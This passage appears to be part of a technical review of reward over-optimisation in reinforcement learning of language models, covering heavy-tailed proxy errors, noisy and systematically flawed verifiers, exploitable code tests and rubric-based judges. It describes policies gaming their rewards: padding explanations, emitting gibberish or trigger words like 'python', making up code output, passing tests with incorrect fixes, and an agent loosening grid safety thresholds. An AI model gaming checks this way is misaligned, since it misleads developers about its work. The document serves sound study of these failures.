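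Heavy-tailed errors can make average gold reward rise and then fall as selection becomes stronger, even when the errors are independent of quality. For example, suppose half of all responses have a gold reward of +1 and half have −1. One response in 1,000, good or bad, also receives a random error of between 100 and 1,000 points. Best-of-10 almost always includes a good response and seldom includes an error, so average gold reward is 0.99. It falls to 0.90 for best-of-100 and 0.37 for best-of-1,000. With 10,000 samples, the winner is nearly always selected because of an error, and the average is back near zero. Quality would start to matter again with millions of samples, because these errors have a maximum size and many responses would be close to it. A truly heavy tail has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is regular and sufficiently heavier than that of gold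 reward, average gold reward returns to its starting value as the score threshold for selection rises.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for power-law errors. If the errors have a thicker tail than the gold reward, the proxy and gold rewards are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

If large errors fall mainly on bad responses, gold reward can fall below its starting level. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which gold reward is never negative and averages 1. Among responses with a proxy reward above 100, it averages about 0.0001 when the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 0.000001 when that chance is 1/x³. The lighter tail (1/x³) lowers gold reward more in this case because a large error then requires an even worse response.

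Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. On random token strings, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but the larger model's results were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings the larger model would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reasonable evidence against the extreme case for those models, but it dates from 2024, and no search can cover every possible text.

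The theorem may not describe ordinary training, for two further reasons. It proves that bad policies exist within the budget, but not that training finds them. It also concerns average proxy reward, which GRPO doesn't maximise directly. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage of one response in a group of 16 can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, however large its reward. Rewards from an exact checker have no tail, because they are always 0 or 1.

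The light tails don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, because independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the response. In their example, gold reward has a standard normal distribution and the verifier is exact except on mediocre responses, those with gold reward between −1 and 1, where it adds unbiased normal noise with a variance of 4. Gold reward averages 0.74 among responses with a proxy reward above 1, but only 0.34 among those above 3, because most very high scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive noise. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually recovers towards 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the best of the mediocre responses need the least noise to pass it. The example still shows that over-optimisation can occur without heavy-tailed or biased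 errors.

### Accuracy on the wrong responses

A reward model's test error is an average over responses that usually come from an earlier policy, not over the ones that optimisation will find. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers whose quality always rose with length. Such a model would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. They had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

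A verifier can have a low average test error and still lead a policy to produce only worthless responses. Suppose the verifier is exact except on one rare kind of response, which makes up 0.1% of the test set and gets a proxy reward of 1 but has a gold reward of 0. All other responses have rewards between 0 and 0.9. The average test error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the proxy produces only the misjudged kind. Its regret, the gold reward it loses compared with the best policy, is 0.9. If the test responses came from the starting policy, the minimum KL divergence from that policy needed to reach this result is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 sampling selects a misjudged response 63% of the time.

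*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough test error guarantees low regret if the data cover everything the policy might do. But for any fixed test error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret. This is because, as in the example, the error on a response with probability q in the test set can be as large as the average error divided by q. To rule out a large error on any response, the average error must be small compared with the probability of the rarest response.

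Text generation can't realistically meet that condition. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token responses, and any policy gives most of them negligible probability.

Some limits on optimisation still give a weaker guarantee. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, so it multiplies the average error by at most n. In the example, best-of-10 can't raise the average error above 0.01. A KL limit gives much less protection. Even a limit of 0.4 nats would allow the share of worthless responses to rise from 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the average error by 100.

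*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between an error that is small on tested examples and one that has a known limit for every feasible policy. A held-out test set measures only the first kind. The second kind makes the proxy safe to maximise, because if average proxy and gold rewards differ by at most ε for every such policy, the policy with the highest proxy reward has a gold reward within 2ε of the best possible.

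### When two rewards rank policies differently

Gold reward can fall even without rare mistakes or heavy tails, because a proxy can be hackable if it weights things differently from the gold reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always makes a definite choice about each room, no change of plan raises one reward and lowers the other, so the proxy is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will choose to clean the attic alone over the other two rooms together, which are worth more, so the proxy is hackable.

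The first proxy is also hackable if policies can be random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it earns 0.5 under both, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general situation when the available policies include an open set, which means some policy together with every small change to its probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable (no change of policy raises one and lowers the other) only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. This follows because average reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action. If you drew the policies as points on a map, those with equal gold reward would lie on parallel lines, and so would those with equal proxy reward. Wherever the two sets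 of lines cross, a small step in the right direction raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the choice to policies with high proxy reward doesn't help, because those also include an open set.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models. It covers finite environments, and even a model with billions of weights can't adjust the probability of every possible text separately, so its policies may not include an open set. Skalse and colleagues found that some infinite sets of policies that don't include an open set allow unhackable pairs and others don't. It is still sensible to assume that any learned reward is hackable.

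*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why training against a hackable proxy often does harm late rather than early. The possible policies, described by how often they take each action in each situation, form a shape with flat sides. Training first moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises gold reward fastest, gold reward rises too. When the policy reaches a side, it can only move along that side, and this new direction may lower gold reward.

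Three responses are enough to see this:

| Response | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that picks at random has an average gold reward of 1.33. The steepest path up the proxy takes probability from C and gives one-fifth of it to A and four-fifths to B. When C's probability reaches zero, the policy picks A 40% of the time and B 60%, which raises gold reward to 1.8. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move probability from A to B, which eventually lowers gold reward to 1, below its starting point. Gradually loosening a KL penalty gives a smoother path, on which gold reward peaks at about 1.54 and then falls towards 1. The proxy has no noise here, and gold reward falls only because the proxy ranks B above A.

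Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. They divide the proxy gain per unit of movement by the fastest possible rate, and stop when this ratio falls below sin θ, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. In the example the angle is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 0.87. The ratio is 1 on the first stretch and 0.33 on the second, so training stops exactly at the peak. If the developer wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.26, and training would continue past the peak.

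The rule is safe whenever the limit on the angle is correct. The researchers tested it in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states, where they could compute everything exactly. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle might decrease. Stopping this early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. For a language model, the shape has far too many dimensions to compute, and nobody knows the angle. The researchers suggest estimating it from expert judgements, which requires collecting true labels.

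### Fixed objectives over many possible outcomes

The amount of information in the proxy matters most when a system can bring about a vast range of outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how many bits about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p} \; D_{KL}\big(\text{coin with chance } v \;\|\; \text{coin with chance } q\big)$$

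Here v is the average true reward the developer requires, and q is slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

In their simplest case, safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and unsafe outcomes have a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the developer wants a safe result half the time. The divergence is then about 4 bits. If any particular outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Comparing two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The number is so large because the developer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and the proxy has to identify safe ones for each possibility.

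In this model, an agent that acts at random can be much safer than a skilled one, because it lacks the ability to reach unusual outcomes. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Random changes to the code would probably achieve nothing. A skilled agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages until a serious one occurred.

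The bound assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. This is false for text, where a judgement about one answer helps to score similar ones, and reward models depend on that. For a single known prompt, the model can also write any response, so p is 1 and the bound falls to 4 bits. It returns to 4 million bits only if there are a million equally likely prompts and nothing learned from one applies to another.

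Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with p now the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that grouping may not help much, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all out of reach. If broad groups are nearly always attainable, a few bits may be enough. The theorem is therefore more worrying for agents that act in unfamiliar environments than for a chatbot whose reward model generalises well. It also applies only to a proxy that the developer fixes in advance.

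Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if it is optimised weakly enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any number of bits of information above zero, there is a proxy with that much information that, when optimised by some limited amount, gives a better policy than the best one chosen without information. The result assumes that policies chosen without information aren't all equally good in practice. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation.

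## Random and systematic errors in a verifier's verdicts

Many verifiers only accept or reject a response, giving a reward of 1 or 0. They can mistakenly accept a wrong response or reject a correct one. Training can still work with a surprising number of these mistakes if they are random. But if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn, even a verifier that looks nearly perfect at the start can ruin the policy.

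Youden's J combines both kinds of mistake in one number, the share of correct responses the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. A verifier that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

### When the error rates stay fixed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that if the two acceptance rates never change, the sign of J decides whether GRPO makes wrong responses rarer or more common. Let a be the acceptance rate for correct responses and b the rate for wrong ones, so J = a − b. If a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt is wrong, the verifier accepts a share q = a(1 − p) + bp overall, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). Under GRPO, the average advantage is therefore (a − q)/σ for a correct response and (b − q)/σ for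 a wrong one. The difference between them is:

$$\frac{a-q}{\sigma} - \frac{b-q}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

For a policy that simply chooses between a correct and a wrong response, the share of wrong ones then changes at the rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from averaging the update over both responses, and the other from converting a change in the policy's internal score into a change in probability. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the probability of a wrong response falls toward 0 if J is positive and rises toward 1 if J is negative.

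Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0.5, and 60% of the policy's responses are wrong. The verifier accepts half of all responses, so σ = 0.5. The average advantage is +0.6 for a correct response and −0.4 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong responses rarer, even though they make up 36% of the responses the verifier accepts.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their equation gives the same ratio for the middle of training, when the share of wrong responses in the example falls from 60% to 30%, but cutting it to 1% takes about four and a half times as long. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as wrong responses disappear, which strengthens the push against the last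 few. If the verifier keeps rejecting a fifth of correct responses, σ stays near 0.4 and the push stays weak.

They tested the prediction on Python problems with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. They treated unit-test results as ground truth and flipped verdicts at random to set J. The starting model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 20.8% with exact verdicts, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and only 0.16% with J = −0.1. Accuracy clearly rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but all the noisy runs were still behind the exact one when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up.

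Two of the runs had the same J of 0.3 but opposite errors. The model solved 16.0% with a strict verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and 14.6% with a lenient verifier that accepted every correct program and 70% of wrong ones. The early stage of training explains this difference better than the late stage. When 87% of programs are wrong, σ is about 0.19 for the strict verifier and 0.44 for the lenient one, so the strict one gives the stronger push. Rad and colleagues link the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their late-stage formulas favour the lenient verifier.

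The equation describes one prompt at a time, so J can be positive on average but negative on some prompts, where training makes the policy worse. If J is 0.9 on half of the prompts and −0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.4, but the policy is learning wrong answers on half of the prompts. The conclusion about the end point also assumes that there is no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles between zero and its value under the reference policy, and settles higher when J is lower. Noise then affects the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

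### How much random noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured more finely how much noise harms training. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, the policy wrote 16 programs for a problem, and with probability p the researchers flipped every test result for all 16.

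To avoid picking each run's luckiest moment, they averaged two fixed evaluations near the end of training. The starting model scored 0.487.

| Noise rate | Runs | Average late score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
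| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With up to 20% noise, the loss was within about one point. But the intervals include a loss of nearly three points, and they cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. The evidence for a sharp drop from 40% noise upward is much stronger than the evidence that 20% noise is harmless.

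The tolerance has a simple algebraic explanation. In the earlier GRPO example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 gave advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Flipping the whole group gives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. The same happens in any group, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r reverses its distance from the mean and leaves the standard deviation alone. If A is the clean advantage, its average under noise is therefore:

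$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains on average, and at 40% noise, only 20% remains. The update's direction stays correct until noise reaches 50%. These results are exact only for the raw update, before GRPO limits each change and the optimiser rescales the update, so they don't predict the final score.

The experiment also had a noise-free penalty of 0.25 points for responses without a proper code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers at any noise rate. Plesner and colleagues say that early responses often ran out of space before finishing, so some of the improvement over the starting model may come from learning to produce a complete answer.

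Flipping individual programs' results did more harm than flipping whole groups' results. At a 10% flip rate, final scores were 0.883 when whole groups flipped together, 0.863 when each program's results flipped separately, and 0.852 when each test result did. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but the way GRPO calculates advantages gives a reason to expect the difference. On a hard problem with one correct program among 16 and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, whole-group flips at 10% leave 80% of the correct program's average advantage. Separate flips leave about 59%, because the verifier will typically accept one or two of the 15 wrong programs, which lowers the correct program's advantage.

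Tolerance also varies widely between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the fixed-rate equation predicts slow learning at worst. In another study in the review, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score.

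Plesner and colleagues redrew the random flips each time a problem came up, so no particular kind of wrong program was reliably rewarded. They also tried replacing the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results. One run per judge isn't enough to show which property of the smaller judge caused the decline, but the pattern looks like over-optimisation rather than noise.

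### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A verifier's errors are random if they are independent of what the response contains, and systematic if they depend on some property of it, such as its format or a particular word. The policy can alter that property, so the verifier's error rates can change during training even though the verifier stays the same.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to an exact checker for decimal sums. They trained two models for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new problems. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly under the sampling settings used in training.

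| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
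| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic rejections mostly just delayed learning. If the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using the format and then learned normally. This happened even when the checker rejected every answer in English and almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to produce repetitive English words that the language detector didn't flag as English. The policy does need some way round the error, and Egashira and colleagues point out that it can't learn a subject if the checker rejects every answer in it.

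Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer within a fixed margin of the right one, the policy learned to give wrong answers inside that margin. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every response in a group then had the same reward, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving.

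The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with its own style of answering. When a response began with "Certainly", the model usually went on to do the sum properly, step by step. Learning to say "Certainly" did no harm in itself, but once every response contained the word, greater accuracy no longer raised the policy's reward. The policy kept some of its ability to solve problems. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model solved 90.0%, against 91.0% after clean training. The word "python" led the models to write code and then make up its output, because they could not run it. In one example the right answer was 79.637 and the model answered −33.0534. Training reinforced this habit until almost every answer was wrong, and even with 16 attempts the Qwen model solved only 4.0% of the problems.

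J does not predict this collapse. A checker that accepts everything containing "python" also accepts every correct answer, so its J can fall to zero but no lower. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at the start, J is 0.99. The fixed-rate equation then predicts fast learning at first and, at worst, a standstill later. It fails because it assumes the checker treats all wrong answers alike and that rewarding one response does not affect how the policy writes others. A language model rewarded for writing code on one problem becomes more likely to write code on all of them, including those it would otherwise have solved.

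Egashira and colleagues measured how well a trigger goes with correct work by its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that an exact checker would give to the responses containing the trigger. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, a phrase that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +1/3, and a phrase that appears only in the wrong ones has −1. The researchers then trained OLMo against 51 different three-word triggers, one run for each. These four illustrate the pattern:

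| Trigger | Share of responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final reward from an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was about as unhelpful but half as common, and the policy learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrase. So whether a flaw does damage can depend on which behaviour the policy learns first.

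Several variations confirm that the initial error rate is a poor guide to the final result. Halving the range of accepted answers to those on one side of the right answer lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse. Rewarding "python" only half the time had almost no effect, because the policy never learned to rely on it. An instruction-tuned model trained against the "python" checker also learned normally, since it never wrote the word. The main pattern held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter model. All of these experiments used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers had designed, so they show what can happen but not how often real verifiers have such flaws.

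### Predicting the damage before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* proposes a way to examine a verifier before training starts. In its task, a gate in a computer system allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the policy has to identify which features determined the decision. There are 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The exact score, or gold reward, is high when the explanation names the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

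The audit gives the verifier pairs of prepared explanations with different gold rewards. Selection error is how often the verifier prefers the explanation with the lower gold reward, counting ties as half. The audit also records whether the verifier's scores are too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Neither measurement needs a policy model.

The researchers trained their policy for 150 steps against each of several faulty verifiers. It started with a gold reward of 0.731, and two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The faulty verifiers led to four different outcomes:

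- **Padding:** One verifier checked only whether the named features were sufficient to settle the decision. Naming every feature always is, so the policy learned to name about eight when three would do. On held-out cases, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while gold reward fell to 0.667. The verifier's selection error was 0.208.
- **Starvation:** Another checked only whether the decision itself was right. The policy already got this right almost every time, so all the responses in a group had the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps taught it nothing. Gold reward ended at 0.714.
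- **Dilution:** A third verifier misread each feature at random. Gold reward reached 0.821 with 5% noise but fell to 0.678 with 15% and 0.641 with 30%.
- **No clear harm:** Some verifiers gave the wrong scores but mostly kept the right order. One of them worked from an outdated copy of the gate with a rule missing, and its policies reached 0.875 and 0.840.

Heavy noise lowered gold reward about as much as padding did, but a developer would have seen different scores. With 15% noise, the verifier's proxy reward was lower than the gold reward, so the results looked worse than they were, while with padding it was close to perfect.

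A language-model judge was also harmless. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit it, because its scores averaged 0.884 at the start of training, when the gold reward was 0.731. But the audit found a selection error of only 0.090 and a slight pessimistic bias, and the policy reached 0.865. This was a single run with a judge whose readings closely matched those of the exact method, so it isn't evidence that judges are safe in general.

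The gold reward lost compared with exact training was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of training steps in which rewards differed within a group. The constant of proportionality was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and rewards that differ within a group in half of the steps, the expected loss is 0.18 for an optimistic verifier and 0.08 for a pessimistic one. An optimistic verifier tends to reward some bad behaviour that the policy can reach, whereas a pessimistic one withholds reward from good behaviour. This matches the difference between systematic acceptances and rejections in the arithmetic experiments.

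The researchers then repeated the work with different software, and in some runs a different model, and the four outcomes appeared again. The verifier that rewarded padding reduced gold reward in all ten new runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. The ratio was 3.2, compared with 2.3 originally, but its interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so only the direction is fairly secure. The size of the damage did not replicate. Rewarding padding had reduced gold reward by 0.218 in the original experiments, but reduced it by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Differences in the number of trainable weights, numerical precision and amount of training did not explain the gap. The policy's initial skill did make a difference, as the loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087 with a better-trained starting model.

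Selection error is a better guide than average accuracy, but its usefulness depends on which examples the developer prepares. The audit revealed the padding problem because its examples included padded explanations. An audit of the "python" checker would have revealed no fault unless someone had thought to include that word in the examples. The method works best when the developer can guess what the policy will produce.

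### Mathematics checkers and code test suites

Mathematics checkers make systematic errors. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers. The answers they accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, because the same quantity can be written in many forms, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

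A language model can recognise more of these forms. Huang and colleagues kept the rules but had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck every answer the rules rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics tests from 58.4% to 60.4%, with GPT-4o grading the answers. They then fine-tuned the small model to check answers better. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%.

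The better checker led to a worse training run. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and its accuracy then collapsed. The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 59.9%, so the fine-tuned checker had been useful until the policy began exploiting it.

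Testing for known tricks wouldn't have reliably predicted the exploitation either. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on each checker. Fine-tuning the small model raised the success rate of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5% and lowered that of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy still used gibberish against the fine-tuned model. The original model was vulnerable to both tricks, but the policy trained against it didn't exploit it. A weakness matters only if the policy finds it, and a test on fixed examples can't determine whether it will. The same kinds of trick worked about 1% of the time or less on checkers that gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

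Code tests tend to err in the opposite direction from mathematical rules, by accepting wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used a much larger set of tests to look for wrong programs that had passed the original MBPP tests. A quick audit before training predicted which problems would produce the most suspected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But when Zhang examined the suspected errors closely, only about 48% of the programs were truly wrong, so the larger test set was flawed too.

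Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The undeserved passes didn't become more common over 800 steps. This error is systematic, but the policy probably learns little from it, because a program that wrongly passes the tests for one problem seldom helps with another. Gupta and Joshi argue that the outcome depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, and less on the error rate, and that this explains much of the disagreement in the field.

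Larger programming tasks offer more room for exploitation. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects that a model must fix so that the project's tests pass. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed on 18.4% of the sampled tasks at the first attempt and on 28.5% after repeated attempts. The figure was at least 25% for R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks made for training. Nobody trained a policy in this audit, so it measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how many a policy would learn to exploit. Repairing the tests can also introduce the opposite error. When a language model wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

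## Language-model judges, rubrics and self-agreement as rewards

When a request has no exact check, such as a question about a symptom or help with a letter, developers can use a language model as the judge. They can also reward the policy for agreeing with itself, although researchers have mostly tried this on mathematics problems, where they can check the results. A stronger judge makes grading more reliable only to the extent that the written criteria cover what matters. Rewarding self-agreement can work as well as training on true answers for a while and then fail completely.

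### Training against a rubric

The criteria in a rubric are usually specific to one prompt, and each has a weight. The reward is the weight of the criteria the judge considers met, divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives three points for naming the likely cause, two for suggesting a test and one for explaining when to see a doctor. A response that does only the first two earns 5/6, or 0.83.

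Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, using about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and 19,800 science prompts in others. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but more expensive to run. The researchers evaluated the results with a panel of three more capable models not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Because these come from three different developers, they are less likely to all share a training judge's blind spots, although OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both training judges.

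Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave too much credit. It wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all science criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of the policy's apparent progress came from such mistakes. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then calculated an exploitation rate:

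$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is deliberately cautious, because credit doesn't count as exploitation if any panel model accepts it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a larger policy didn't prevent the increase. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

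The starting rate of 39% covers only criteria that have just gained credit, many of which are probably borderline, so it can be high even though the judge agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria. The rate might also rise partly because the policy runs out of criteria it can learn to meet. The reward curves are therefore better evidence of harm. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

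In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge's reward peaked near the end of training. The panel reward at that point was less than 2% below its best, so by the panel's scores most of the later training was wasted rather than harmful.

The panel is also an imperfect stand-in for ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of graded responses, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, was as accurate as the panel, so some of the credits it gave that the panel counted as wrong may be reasonable. GPT-4o-mini scored only about five points below the panel, yet training against it stalled.

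The researchers also used a language model to sort about 53,000 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge assumed something that was not in the response. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. The mix barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have caused more of the same mistakes rather than new kinds.

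### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They add the rubric to the prompt and have the policy write ten responses. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable it finds the same response without it:

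$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big] \text{ per token}$$

The gap is normally negative. At −0.3, a typical token is about 1.35 (e^0.3) times as probable with the rubric as without it. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

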